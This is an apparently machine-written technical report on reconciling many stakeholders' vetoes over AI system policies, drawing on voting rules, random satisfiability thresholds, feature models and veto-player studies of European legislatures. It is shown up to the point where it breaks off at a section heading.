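In the last column, "could block" means under the Disapproval Veto Core. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never made either mistake, as its definition guarantees.

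CoVal comes closest to a choice among AI policies. In 55% of its elections, at least one of the four responses was acceptable to everyone. The researchers left out prompts for which nobody flagged a response, which lowers the figure, but they counted every unflagged response as accepted, which probably raises it. The raters also judged single responses rather than policies, and they held no vetoes.

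The Moral Machine result shows that similar parties' choices can be far from independent. In ten of its elections, each country approved only its favourite 20 of the 100 options. If the countries had chosen independently, the chance that all 137 approved the same option in a given election would have been about 1 in 10^94, but they did so in all ten. Averaging the answers within a country removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so 137 real veto holders would probably agree less.

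For kidney allocation, requiring unanimity left no patient in any of the 60 elections, but a slightly lower quota would often have left at least one. In at least half of the elections, some patient had the approval of about 96% of the 301 people. Each person approves a random patient with probability one half, so if people's approvals were independent, even one patient with that much support would be practically impossible.

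A rule can also keep the unanimous veto as long as at least one option survives it. Dong and colleagues first apply the Approval-Weighted Veto Core and then compare the remaining options in pairs, counting the parties who accept only one of the two, or who reject both but prefer one. If any options are acceptable to everyone, the combined rule returns exactly those. Otherwise it falls back on options that do well in the comparisons. Their analysis assumes that parties are truthful, but a party that expected to like the fallback could reject every option to trigger it.

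When budgets are doubled, adding a party that rejects an option can cause the rule to accept it, because the parties who blocked it before are now a smaller share of the total. Dong and colleagues found options that were accepted only because of such added parties in 56 of the 60 kidney elections and 31 of the 319 CoVal elections. This can't happen under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because adding a party that rejects an option doesn't change the number of parties who accept it.

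### Minimising the number of rejections

When no lottery over versions of a system satisfies everyone, the developer can look for the lottery that the fewest parties reject. For the four conflicting parties in the section on lotteries, dividing requests equally among versions 1, 2 and 3 leaves only one party dissatisfied, while using any single version leaves at least two dissatisfied.

Teh and Goldberg proved that finding the best lottery is hard even for a developer who knows every party's requirements. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get as close to the minimum as the developer wants, even when every party scores each version either 0 or 1.

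Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network of q points, each with three links. Each point becomes a version of the system, and one spare version is added. For each point, one party wants that point's version to handle at least 1/q of requests. For each link, q² identical parties want the versions at its two ends to handle at most 1/q between them. Exceeding one link's limit causes q² rejections, more than sending every request to the spare version would, so the best lottery respects every limit. The party for at least one end of each link must then be unsatisfied. The points whose parties are unsatisfied therefore touch every link, and minimising rejections means finding the smallest such set.

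The problem is manageable with few versions. At least one best lottery always lies at a corner where the boundaries of the parties' acceptable sets meet each other or the edges of the space of lotteries. With 500 parties and three versions, there are at most about 126,000 such corners to check, but with ten versions there could be as many as 6 × 10^18.

The search is also easier when only a few rejections are allowed. By Helly's theorem, any conflict contains a group of at most m parties who cannot all be satisfied. An algorithm can try dropping each member of that group in turn, then look for the next conflict among the remaining parties. With three versions and at most five rejections, it follows at most 3^5 = 243 sequences of dropped parties.

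### Choosing whom to ask

A developer with thousands of customers can't learn all their requirements. Teh and Goldberg proved that the developer can question a random sample of them and choose the lottery that the fewest sampled customers reject. The sample size needed to keep the extra rejections below a given share of all customers doesn't grow with the number of customers.

The explicit guarantee is very loose. With three versions, it requires a sample of about 1.25 million parties for 95% confidence that extra rejections are at most 5%. The experimental results were far more encouraging. For each of two settings, the researchers generated 20 populations of 500 parties who judged lotteries over three versions. In every population, 85% of the parties accepted one built-in lottery, by a clear margin in one setting and only narrowly in the other. The researchers drew six random samples of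 each size from every population and compared the lottery chosen from each sample with the true optimum.

| Method | Parties drawn | Extra rejections, clear margins | Extra rejections, narrow margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for the sample | 30 | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact optimum for the sample | 120 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Exact optimum for the sample | 480 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear program, small safety margin | 120 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
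| Linear program, larger safety margin | 120 | 0.5% | 9.2% |

The linear program is faster and remains practical with many versions. It penalises a lottery for each party that rejects it and, more lightly, for each party that accepts it by less than a chosen safety margin. The larger margin worked best when most parties were comfortably satisfied and worst when they were barely satisfied, so a developer would need to know roughly how close the parties are to their limits.

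The built-in lottery makes these populations unusually easy to satisfy. If the parties' margins were independent and symmetric about zero, as in the earlier calculation for lotteries, any given lottery would satisfy about half of the parties, and well over a third of the 500 would reject even the best lottery.

The guarantee requires random selection. Suppose the developer always consults the same teams, and they accept any mixture of versions 1 and 2 but nothing that includes version 3. The unconsulted parties might all accept only version 1, or all accept only version 2, and further questions to the same teams can't reveal which. Whatever lottery the developer picks, in at least one of these cases every unconsulted party rejects it, even though one of the two versions would have satisfied everyone. This example underlies the bound from the first section. Teh and Goldberg proved that when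 there are at least three versions, every deterministic method of choosing questions can lead to one unnecessary rejection for each unconsulted party. A company that consults only its internal teams and largest customers therefore can't guarantee anything to the other parties.

### The case for absolute vetoes

Under a 95% quota with 830 parties, a policy can pass over the objections of 41, even if all 41 expect a catastrophe and the other 789 only slightly prefer the policy. Minimising rejections has the same weakness, since a party that fears a disaster counts the same as one that narrowly misses its target. Teh and Goldberg regard unanimity as suited to requirements that are all mandatory.

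Moulin's limit leaves a small party with little protection. If one of 132 parties considers 2% of the policies catastrophic, its guaranteed veto covers fewer than half of those policies. The Disapproval Veto Core also includes at least one policy even when every party rejects every policy, whereas an empty safe set would have shown the developer that none should be deployed. Parties can agree to a quota only for vetoes they have the authority to give up, and a regulator whose veto comes from a statute may lack that authority.

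A compromise is to keep some vetoes absolute and relax the rest. Bischof, Kainz and Valerio propose this in *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (2026) for a business park where electric cars share a limited power supply. The limits of the fuses and transformers are absolute, but drivers' wishes have priorities and can be relaxed, so a driver who asked for a full battery by 16:00 may get 80%. The three Siemens researchers have not yet evaluated their design.

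Keeping a few absolute vetoes costs less than might be expected. Suppose that each party still rejects 10% of the million policies, but only one rejection in ten is absolute. A policy then passes if nobody rejects it absolutely and at least 95% of the parties accept it. By the same method as before, the break-even number is

ln M / [0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.09)] ≈ 631

compared with 830 under the plain 95% quota and 132 under unanimity. With a 90% quota, the absolute vetoes matter more, because they bring back a limit of about 1,379 parties where there was none.

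These gains depend on parties reserving absolute vetoes for what they can't accept. If they declare every rejection absolute, the break-even number returns to 132. Bischof and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that self-interested groups will misstate their priorities. The parties could limit absolute vetoes by letting each party forbid slightly less than 1/n of the list, so that these vetoes alone could never exclude every policy. With 631 parties, however, each could forbid only about 0.16% of the policies, less than a sixth of the 1% assumed above.

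## Computer experiments on random and real formulas

A quota provides less protection than a veto, so the parties will want to know whether they have enough requirements to need a quota. For a policy with a hundred design choices, they can learn this from computer experiments but not from the threshold theorems. Researchers draw thousands of random lists of clauses, run a program to check whether any policy satisfies each list, and count the lists that can be satisfied.

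### The first experiments

In 1991, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, looked for difficult cases of several famous search problems. One was to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. They tested 20 random networks at each setting and found that, as the number of links rose, there was an abrupt change from almost no networks having such a trip to almost all having one. Their search program took longest near this change. Network colouring and k-SAT showed the same pattern. The samples were tiny, though, with each point on the colouring curves averaging about five networks. Those curves also have no points in the middle of the transition, because the networks there took too long to solve.

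Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that problems with efficient algorithms have no such transition, or have one only at a fixed, small size. They had seen no transition for formulas with two-way clauses, which already had an efficient algorithm. But in 1992, proofs by Chvátal, Reed and Goerdt established a transition for these formulas at a density of 1, refuting the conjecture almost at once.

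In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed how to produce hard lists reliably. Many earlier tests had used clauses of random length, in which each possible setting appears with a fixed probability. In *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, Cook and Mitchell (1997) explain that such lists are easy because a few random guesses almost always include a solution. With 100 design choices and a probability of 10%, a given policy violates only about one such clause in 38,000.

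Mitchell and colleagues fixed the length at three choices per clause. Their program, a version of the standard method DPLL, sets one design choice, makes any other settings this forces, and goes back to try the opposite when it reaches a contradiction. With 50 design choices, it took little work below a density of 3 and a moderate amount above 6. It took far more work in between, peaking near 4.3, where about half of the lists had a solution. At low densities, the program soon finds one of the many safe policies, and at high densities, every attempt fails after a few settings. Near the peak, an attempt can go a long way before it fails.

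*Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992) extended the tests to more design choices. As the number of choices grew, the share of solvable lists rose at densities below 4.2 and fell at densities above it, as expected if there is a threshold near 4.2.

The effort at the peak grows exponentially, but slowly enough that small problems can still be solved. Cook and Mitchell report that in experiments by Crawford and Auton, the average effort near the transition grew roughly as 2^(N/19.5), so about 20 extra design choices doubled it. Going from 100 choices to 200 therefore multiplies the effort by about 35, and going from 100 to 400 by about 43,000. At higher densities, the effort grew only as about 2^(N/68).

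In 1997, programs that could prove that a list had no solution were far too slow to be practical on many lists with much more than 400 choices. WalkSAT, which repairs one violated clause at a time, solved about half of the lists with 2,000 choices and 8,480 clauses, averaging about an hour each. Only about half of such lists should have a solution, so it probably missed few that did. But WalkSAT can't show that a list has no solution, which a developer needs to know before asking anyone to give up a veto.

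### Fifty to two hundred design choices

*Finite-size scaling*, a method from statistical physics, describes the transition at every size with one curve. *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions* (Kirkpatrick and Selman, 1994) made the method widely known for k-SAT. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* (Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues) had reported results from the same project a little earlier, using 10,000 random lists for each data point.

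They plotted the share of lists without a solution against

y = N^(1/ν) × (α − α_c)/α_c

Here α_c is the density at which the curves for different N cross, and the exponent ν describes how fast the transition narrows. For three-way clauses, α_c = 4.17 and ν = 1.5 made the curves for 12 to 100 design choices fall on top of one another. Half of the lists have a solution at a density of about

4.17 + 3.1/N^(2/3)

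which is 4.31 for N = 100. Crawford and Auton fitted their own data with 4.24 + 6/N, which gives 4.30. The two fits disagree about infinitely large problems but hardly at all about a hundred choices. With ten clauses from each veto holder, both put the halfway point at 43 veto holders, one more than the 42 that fall just below the predicted threshold.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that the curves for clauses of three or more choices have nearly the same shape around the halfway point. As clauses get longer, the shape approaches the one for independent policies. Centring that shape on the measured halfway point gives a rough estimate of how gradual the transition is. In the table, each veto holder is again assumed to contribute ten three-way clauses.

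| Design choices | 75% chance of a safe policy | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 veto holders | 22 | 24 |
| 100 | 41 veto holders | 43 | 46 |
| 200 | 83 veto holders | 85 | 88 |

With 100 choices, adding four or five veto holders lowers the chance from 75% to 25%. If the policies were independent, adding little more than one would have the same effect. The estimate is less reliable further from the middle of this range. For 50 veto holders it gives 6%, but counting fewer policies per clump proves that the chance is at most about 3%.

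Small size matters more for two-way clauses. With 100 design choices, the fitted curve for these clauses reaches the halfway point at a density of about 1.38. At that density, about 14 veto holders with ten clauses each would have an even chance of a safe policy, compared with the 10 veto holders that the limit theorem gives.

The experimental thresholds agree well with the theory. For clauses of three to six choices, the experimental values of α_c were 4.17, 9.75, 20.9 and 43.2, between 0.4% and 2.3% below what the cavity method later predicted. For three, four and five choices, the gap is larger than the error bars, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues called subjective. Extrapolating from at most 100 design choices to infinitely many probably explains the gap.

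The exponent of 1.5 can't hold for very large N either. As with the odd-or-even equations, a clause has no effect on whether a safe policy exists if one of its design choices appears in no other clause. The number of these harmless clauses varies randomly by an amount proportional to √N, so the transition, measured in clauses, must be at least that wide. An exponent of 1.5 gives a width proportional to N^(1/3), which is too narrow when N is very large. Near the threshold for three-way clauses, only about one clause in 100,000 is harmless, so a developer with 200 choices can ignore the correction.

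### Strict and lenient clauses together

Real parties will bring clauses of different lengths. In *2+p-SAT*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues studied lists in which a share p of the clauses name three design choices and the rest name two. They added random clauses to each list until no policy satisfied it, and recorded the density at that point. Each curve comes from 10,000 to 40,000 lists, with up to 10,000 design choices for clauses that name two and up to 250 for clauses that name three.

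The two-way clauses alone rule out every policy once they number more than N, so the threshold can't be higher than 1/(1 − p). Statistical physics calculations predicted that the threshold equals 1/(1 − p) until p reaches about 0.41, and the experiments matched this prediction. A proof covered values of p up to 0.4. *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023) reports a slightly stronger theorem. If a list of random two-way clauses is below its own threshold, one can add 0.703N random three-way clauses and a solution will still almost surely exist for large N.

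The large-N thresholds for veto holders who each bring ten clauses about 100 design choices are:

| Two-way clauses each | Three-way clauses each | Threshold number of veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 42.7 |

In the first three rows, the veto holders reach the threshold when their lists contain 100 two-way clauses in total. A mediator who persuaded them all to drop their three-way clauses would not raise the limit on the number of veto holders. Removing one two-way clause from each list in the third row would raise that limit to about 20.

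The stricter two-way clauses set the limit alone only when they make up at least 59% of the list, but a smaller share still lowers it. Suppose each veto holder brings two two-way clauses and eight three-way ones. The two-way clauses alone would allow 50 veto holders, and the three-way clauses alone about 53. For the combined list, the first-moment bound is 42, and the true threshold is probably lower. The bound would be 52 if all ten clauses were three-way.

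The mixture also determines how abruptly design choices freeze, meaning that they have the same setting in every policy that violates the fewest clauses. Monasson and colleagues found that as the density passes the threshold, the share of frozen choices grows gradually from zero with two-way clauses but jumps to about half with three-way clauses. A program that sets a frozen choice wrongly at the start may search for a long time before it detects the mistake.

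Solving effort showed the same division. At the halfway point, median effort grew in proportion to N for p = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but exponentially for p = 0.6. The low effort at p = 0.4 applies to typical random lists; in the worst case, any mixture that can include three-way clauses is as hard as k-SAT in general. The transition is also wider when two-way clauses dominate, with an exponent ν of about 2.8. Halving the width then takes seven times as many design choices, compared with about three times for three-way clauses alone.

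### Choices that many parties care about

In random k-SAT, every design choice is equally likely to appear in a clause, but in a hospital, more people will have demands about stored transcripts than about the chatbot's greeting.

Making the list more even than a random one lowers the threshold. When both settings of a choice appear equally often, a policy can't satisfy more clauses by picking the more common one. Cook and Mitchell describe experiments by Bayardo and Schrag in which every setting appeared equally often. With three-way clauses, the transition moved from about 4.3 to about 3.6, or from 43 veto holders to 36 in the example with 100 choices. The lists near the transition were also significantly harder for DPLL.

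Concentrating the clauses on a few choices can lower the threshold too. For two-way clauses, the chains of forced settings show by how much. Suppose choice i receives a share pᵢ of all the mentions. A forced setting then forces, on average, αN × (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²) others. The chains start to spread through the policy when this number reaches one, so the threshold is roughly

α = 1/(N × (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²))

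When all shares are equal, this gives the usual value of 1. If ten of the hundred choices receive half the mentions, it gives 0.36, so the limit falls from ten veto holders to fewer than four.

The same concentration lowers the threshold for three-way clauses, though less. One clause in eight falls entirely within the popular tenth of the choices. The group's clause density is 1.25 times the overall density, so for large N the group alone has no solution once the overall density exceeds about 3.41, instead of 4.267. If the popular group were only a twentieth of the choices, that limit would be 1.71. The first-moment bound does not change, because each clause still rules out an eighth of all policies.

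Researchers often model such unevenness with a *power law*, in which the number of choices that appear more than x times falls in proportion to x^(1−β). A smaller β means that the most popular choices get a larger share of the mentions. *Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Random 2-SAT in Configuration Model* (2019) studies the case of two-way clauses. With three-way clauses, the three most popular choices each receive a share of the mentions of order N^(−(β−2)/(β−1)) when β is greater than 2. The number of clauses that name exactly those three choices is therefore of order

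N^(1 − 3(β−2)/(β−1))

This number grows with N when β is below 2.5. The list eventually contains all eight possible clauses on the same three choices, which no policy can satisfy all at once. So at any fixed density, a large enough problem has no safe policy. For β = 2.3, the number is about 4 with a hundred design choices and 70 with a million, apart from a constant factor, so the effect may be weak in small problems.

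This kind of conflict also makes the transition less sharp. It arises only when chance has produced all eight clauses, and raising the probability of that from 10% to 90% takes about three times as many clauses in the formula, no matter how many design choices there are.

*Bounds on the Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Distributed Random SAT* (2017) compares limit theorems for power-law lists with experiments on three-way clauses and a million design choices. The solver MiniSat checked whether the lists had solutions. No one would expect MiniSat to settle uniform random lists that long near their threshold, so many power-law lists must be far easier. But lists far from a threshold are easy in any model, so length alone doesn't show how much the uneven mentions helped.

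### Departments and communities

Requirements may also fall into groups, with many clauses about choices in the same department and few that connect departments. To measure this, researchers link two design choices when they appear in the same clause, then divide the resulting network into communities. For each community, they take the share of all links that lie inside it and subtract the share expected if links were random, which is the square of the community's share of all link ends. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) defines *modularity* as the highest sum of these differences that any division achieves.

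The ring of 200 hospital departments has high modularity. Suppose each ten-way clause draws its choices at random from two neighbouring departments. If each community is ten departments in a row, about 95% of the links stay inside a community. If the links were random, 5% would, so the modularity is at least 0.90.

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) compared formulas from the industrial section of a 2013 solver competition with random 3-SAT formulas. *Community-based 3-SAT Formulas with a Predefined Solution* (2019) summarises evidence that industrial formulas usually have high modularity and uniform random ones low modularity. It also reports that several studies found a correlation between community structure and the running times of modern solvers, which learn a new clause from each contradiction they find.

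High modularity alone can't explain short running times. If a hard random list is copied 100 times, with each copy about different design choices, treating each copy as a community gives a modularity of at least 0.99, but a solver still has to deal with the original hard list. The ease of industrial formulas must therefore depend partly on what happens inside the communities. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) looks there for smaller communities within larger ones.

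Dividing requirements into communities can also make a safe policy less likely. Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot in 20 hospitals, each with three design choices of its own, and no hospital may start until all of them have a safe policy. If each hospital has four random two-way requirements, the table in the first section gives each a 98.2% chance of having a safe policy, so the chance that all 20 have one is 69%. With five requirements each, that chance falls to 5%. With 200 hospitals and four requirements each, it is 2.5%. In uniform random k-SAT below the threshold, a larger problem with the same density is more likely to have a safe policy, but here each added hospital brings another chance of a conflict. The company can avoid most of this problem by letting each hospital start once it has a safe policy.

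### Rules that people wrote for real products

Engineers describe the options of a configurable product, such as an operating system, in a *feature model*, which lists the features a version may include and the rules about which features require or exclude others. Each feature corresponds to a design choice and each rule to one or more clauses, so a feature model is a long list of requirements written by people. Mendonca and colleagues concluded in 2009 that SAT solvers can easily analyse such models. *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy* (2015) reached the same conclusion for large models of real systems, which can contain many thousands of rules.

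The form of the rules is one reason to expect this. "This feature requires that one" and "these two features exclude each other" are both Horn clauses, and a solver can handle a list of Horn clauses without searching. Rules that require at least one of several features aren't Horn clauses, but when they make up a small part of the list, the solver has much less to search through.

The number of rules may also grow more slowly than the number of choices. Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention a system that Digital Equipment used for checking whether computer orders were complete and consistent. In 1979 it had 250 rules for 100 parts. Ten years later it had nearly 20,000 rules for 30,000 parts, so the rules per part had fallen from 2.5 to about 0.7. These rules weren't random clauses, so 0.7 isn't comparable with the threshold of 4.267. But a developer whose policies gain new options as fast as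 veto holders add requirements may never approach a threshold.

Feature models are almost no evidence of how often people's requirements conflict, because they describe products that exist. If an early set of rules had excluded every possible version, the engineers would have had nothing to sell and would have changed a rule. Even if half of all first drafts were contradictory, every finished model would still have a solution. The engineers also usually worked for one company, which could overrule a department that insisted on an impossible rule, whereas nobody can overrule a veto holder in this way.

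Artificial formulas that imitate industrial ones can't tell us how often industrial formulas have a solution. In *Random SAT Instances à la Carte*, Ansótegui et al. choose the number of clauses to make about half of their formulas solvable, so that share reflects the density they chose.

Old versions of feature models would be more informative. If a company kept every draft, researchers could run a solver on each one and count how many had no solution before someone repaired them. For AI policies, the equivalent record would be each veto holder's first written demands, before negotiations began.

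## Records of legislatures with several veto players

Legislatures publicly record what parties with vetoes agreed to. Political scientists have used these records to study whether governments pass fewer laws when more parties can block them, or when those parties' policy positions are further apart. Much of this work tests the theory in George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), which is built around *veto players*, the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change.

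In Greece, for example, parliament alone can change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. Each veto player compares a proposal with the *status quo*, the policy already in force. The *winset* contains the policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. It is therefore a safe set in which each party's acceptable set contains the policies it prefers to the status quo.

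As with any safe set, a new veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, because a policy must still satisfy all the earlier players.

### Two budgets

Tsebelis illustrates the theory with legislators who set a defence budget and a social security budget. Each has an ideal pair of budgets and prefers whichever proposal lies closer to it. Here is a constructed example, in billions of euros, where the status quo is 50 for each budget:

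| Party | Ideal defence budget | Ideal social security budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions party | 50 | 70 |
| Defence party | 70 | 50 |
| Centre party | 60 | 60 |
| Austerity party | 40 | 40 |

On a map with one budget on each axis, the policies that a party prefers to the status quo fill a circle around its ideal point, and the circle's edge passes through the status quo. If only the pensions party and the defence party have vetoes, the winset is the lens where their circles overlap. It includes the policy that sets both budgets at 60, which is about 14 from each party's ideal point, while the status quo is 20 from each.

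Giving the centre party a veto changes nothing, because it also prefers every policy in the lens to the status quo. This is an instance of the *absorption rule*. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) proves the rule's general form, which is that a new veto player has no effect if its ideal point lies within the area that the other players' ideal points span. For two players this area is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle.

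If all the existing players prefer a policy X to the status quo, their ideal points all lie on X's side of the line halfway between the two. The whole area between those ideal points is on X's side too, so a newcomer whose ideal point is in that area also prefers X.

If the austerity party gets a veto, no change can pass. The status quo lies inside the triangle formed by the ideals of the pensions, defence and austerity parties, so any change moves the budgets further from at least one party's ideal. Any two of the three could still agree on a change. The pensions and austerity parties, for instance, would both prefer 44 for defence and 53 for social security to the status quo.

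In the model of independent vetoes with p = 0.9, each new veto holder removes about a tenth of the remaining policies on average. Here the centre party removes none and the austerity party removes all of them.

Absorption depends on parties judging policies only by distance. It can fail when a veto holder with moderate views has a hard requirement that nobody else shares. For example, if the centre party also refused any total above 110, it would veto a policy of 60 for each budget, even though the pensions and defence parties accept it.

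### More players and more issues

Some change benefits every veto player exactly when all their ideal points lie on one side of some line through the status quo (a hyperplane if there are more than two issues). Wendel's theorem therefore gives the chance that such a change exists, meaning that the winset is non-empty, if the players' ideal points are independent and each is as likely to lie in one direction from the status quo as in the opposite one. The percentages below are this report's own calculation.

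| Veto players | One issue | Two issues | Five issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |

The chance that some policy satisfies every veto player is one half when there are twice as many players as issues. Extra issues raise this chance because a player can give way on one issue in return for a gain on another.

A shared dislike of the status quo also makes agreement more likely. With one issue and ten players, the chance that some change satisfies everyone rises from 0.2% to 35% if each player independently has a 90% chance of wanting to move policy in the same direction.

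### Who has a veto

In parliamentary systems, Tsebelis counts each party in a stable governing coalition as a veto player and adds any president or second chamber that can block laws. He then leaves out absorbed players, such as a French president from the same majority as the government, who adds nothing. A president from the other side can matter. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

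A chamber that decides by majority is less predictable than a single person, because different majorities may accept different changes. The policies that some majority prefers to the status quo all lie within d + 2r of the chamber's central point, where d is the distance from that point to the status quo and r is the radius of a small central region called the *yolk*. For a single person, r is zero. Small changes may therefore pass even when the status quo lies inside the triangle formed by the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis suggests that this is why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes later succeeded.

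### Seventy-five labour laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory's prediction that governments produce fewer significant laws when they contain more parties and when those parties are further apart. He studied laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. He identified the laws using NATLEX, a database kept by the International Labour Organization, and Roger Blanpain's encyclopedia of labour law. He concluded that the evidence supported the prediction.

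There were only 75 significant laws, or about one per country every two years. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) report in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that ideological distance had a negative and statistically significant effect across all governments combined. When Tsebelis separated the types of government, the estimates stayed negative, but only the one for *minimal winning* cabinets, which would lose their parliamentary majority if any party left, remained significant. With so few laws, the test could easily have missed an effect in the other types.

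### Reforms in 13 countries

Angelova and colleagues collected a much larger record of about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 Western European countries from roughly 1985 to 2005. They extracted these from more than 1,000 reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and over 200 by the OECD. They counted each concrete change separately, even within a package, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit. They excluded statements that named no concrete change, such as one that the government had begun to fight unemployment.

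The researchers placed parties on a left–right scale using the parties' election manifestos, then measured the distance between the two most extreme parties in each government. Countries averaged 17.7 reforms a year. The estimates below adjust for recessions, elections and how far each government stood from its predecessors.

| Type of government | Change in yearly reforms per unit of distance | 95% confidence interval |
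|---|---|---|
| All types together | −0.33 | −1.38 to 0.73 |
| Minimal winning | −1.74 | −2.69 to −0.80 |
| Minority or oversized | +0.48 | −0.71 to 1.67 |

For minimal winning cabinets, an increase in distance from zero to 3.34 units, one of the largest distances in the data, meant about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, nearly a third of the average. Distance had no clear effect for the other cabinet types, probably because the researchers counted every governing party as a veto player, which is accurate mainly for minimal winning cabinets. The other parties in an oversized coalition can outvote a surplus member, and a minority government needs votes from opposition parties that the measure leaves out. Tsebelis had already found signs of the same difference between cabinet types, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

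The evidence that ideological distance matters is still modest. The model without it scored 1,995 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra variables, where a lower score is better. The model that let the effect of distance depend on the type of government scored 1,994.

The effect of distance between governing parties is also hard to separate from the effect of their number in these results. A single-party government has a distance of zero, and the main models don't include a variable for the number of parties. Some of the apparent effect of distance could therefore come from having any coalition partner at all.

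Angelova and colleagues report mixed results from other tests. Amie Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws between the 1950s and the 1990s, but her count did not separate important laws from minor ones. A study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect of distance. Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 democracies.

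### Unanimity in the European Union

Under the Luxembourg compromise, the European Union's Council of Ministers normally decided by unanimity, so every member government was a veto player. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, a form of quota, for many decisions. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the members completed the single market within five years, according to Tsebelis.

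Some of these laws passed against a government's wishes. Vaubel (2014) counts at least 15 labour directives that the Council had adopted under the new rule by 1993. One was the Working Time Directive, which Britain could have blocked under unanimity. The British government challenged it in the European Court of Justice, which upheld it with minor modifications.

This fits the theory but doesn't show how much of the new legislation resulted from the voting rule. The governments changed the rule partly because they wanted a single market, so they might have passed many of the same laws anyway.

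Adding a member does not necessarily make unanimity harder to reach. By the absorption rule, a new member whose position lies among those of the existing members removes no options. But the new position must lie among the existing ones on all the issues taken together, which becomes less likely as the number of issues grows.

### Laws that nobody proposes

Passed laws are an incomplete record of what veto players would accept, because governments avoid proposals they expect to fail. After the left won power in France in 1981, its opponents challenged most important government decisions before the Constitutional Council. Tsebelis describes how the majority began copying the language of earlier rulings into its laws so that the council would not strike them down, which meant the council's requirements shaped even laws it did not reject.

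Adding failed bills to the record corrects part of this bias. *Data Base and Sampling* does this for 18 Western European countries, where specialists randomly selected unsuccessful bills on working time and employment contracts. But the record still omits proposals that nobody thought worth introducing.

A legislature may pass few laws because nobody wanted a change, so a low count doesn't prove that vetoes blocked others. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, which covers 94 democracies, treats the absence of strong barriers as necessary but not sufficient for significant constitutional amendments. If so, the amount of change should vary widely among countries with few veto players and be consistently small among countries with many, a pattern that a comparison of averages can miss.

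Bargaining makes the parties' true limits harder to see, because a party may vote for a law it dislikes in exchange for something it wants. Suppose one proposal gives the pensions party two units of benefit and takes one from the defence party, while another does the reverse. Each proposal fails alone, but both parties gain from passing them together. A related objection, in an Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's 2002 book, is that veto holders can trade their vetoes for favours.

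Parties also have reasons to appear stricter than they are. Tsebelis notes that a party leader whose views are far from those of coalition partners may want a party vote before negotiations, because the vote limits what the leader can concede. Researchers who infer preferences from manifestos or votes may mistake such a bargaining position for a real limit. Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003) treats measuring preferences as a central difficulty for such studies.

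### Deadlock leaves the old policy in force

When the winset is empty, the status quo continues, even if some veto players find it intolerable. In the budget example, the state keeps spending 50 on each item although the austerity party wants less. If that party instead had a hard limit of 90 on total spending, the safe set would exclude the status quo too, but the old budget would still apply. Legislative deadlock is therefore not evidence of an empty safe set. By contrast, a hospital with an empty safe set can't keep even its old chatbot.

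Unlike hard requirements, veto players in Tsebelis's theory also become easier to satisfy as the status quo gets worse. If both budgets had started at 30, all four parties would have preferred 40 for each, but with the same ideals they can't agree on any change from 50. Angelova and colleagues found about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, which may partly reflect this effect, though a recession also creates more problems for governments to address.

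The reform data fit the model of opposed interests better than the model of independent vetoes, because the parties' preferences seem to matter where each had a real veto. The data don't rule out an effect of the number of veto players, and they can't be used to estimate p. In minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms falls from about 21 a year at the smallest distance to 14 at the largest. If ministers drew their proposals at random, adding one independent partner who accepted two thirds of them would produce the same fall. But ministers choose proposals they expect their partners to accept, so the partners might accept a much smaller share of randomly drawn ones.

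Coalition parties also choose one another and can decline to govern together if they expect constant deadlock. The veto holders of an AI system often have no such choice. The hospital can't pick a more agreeable regulator, and its data protection officer has to apply the law whatever the patients' representative wants.

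## Tests of AI systems under many requirements

An AI system's reply can break one of several requirements either because no reply could meet them all, which is the single-reply equivalent of an empty safe set, or because the system failed to produce a reply that would. A hospital that mistakes the second case for the first may press a veto holder to give up a requirement that a better chatbot could have met along with the others.

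Most published tests measure the second failure, because their designers choose compatible instructions. A few studies provide some evidence about the first. None of them estimates the acceptance probability p, the correlation among actual veto holders or the overlap of their requirements, because nobody in these tests had a veto over a list of AI policies.

### Long lists of compatible instructions

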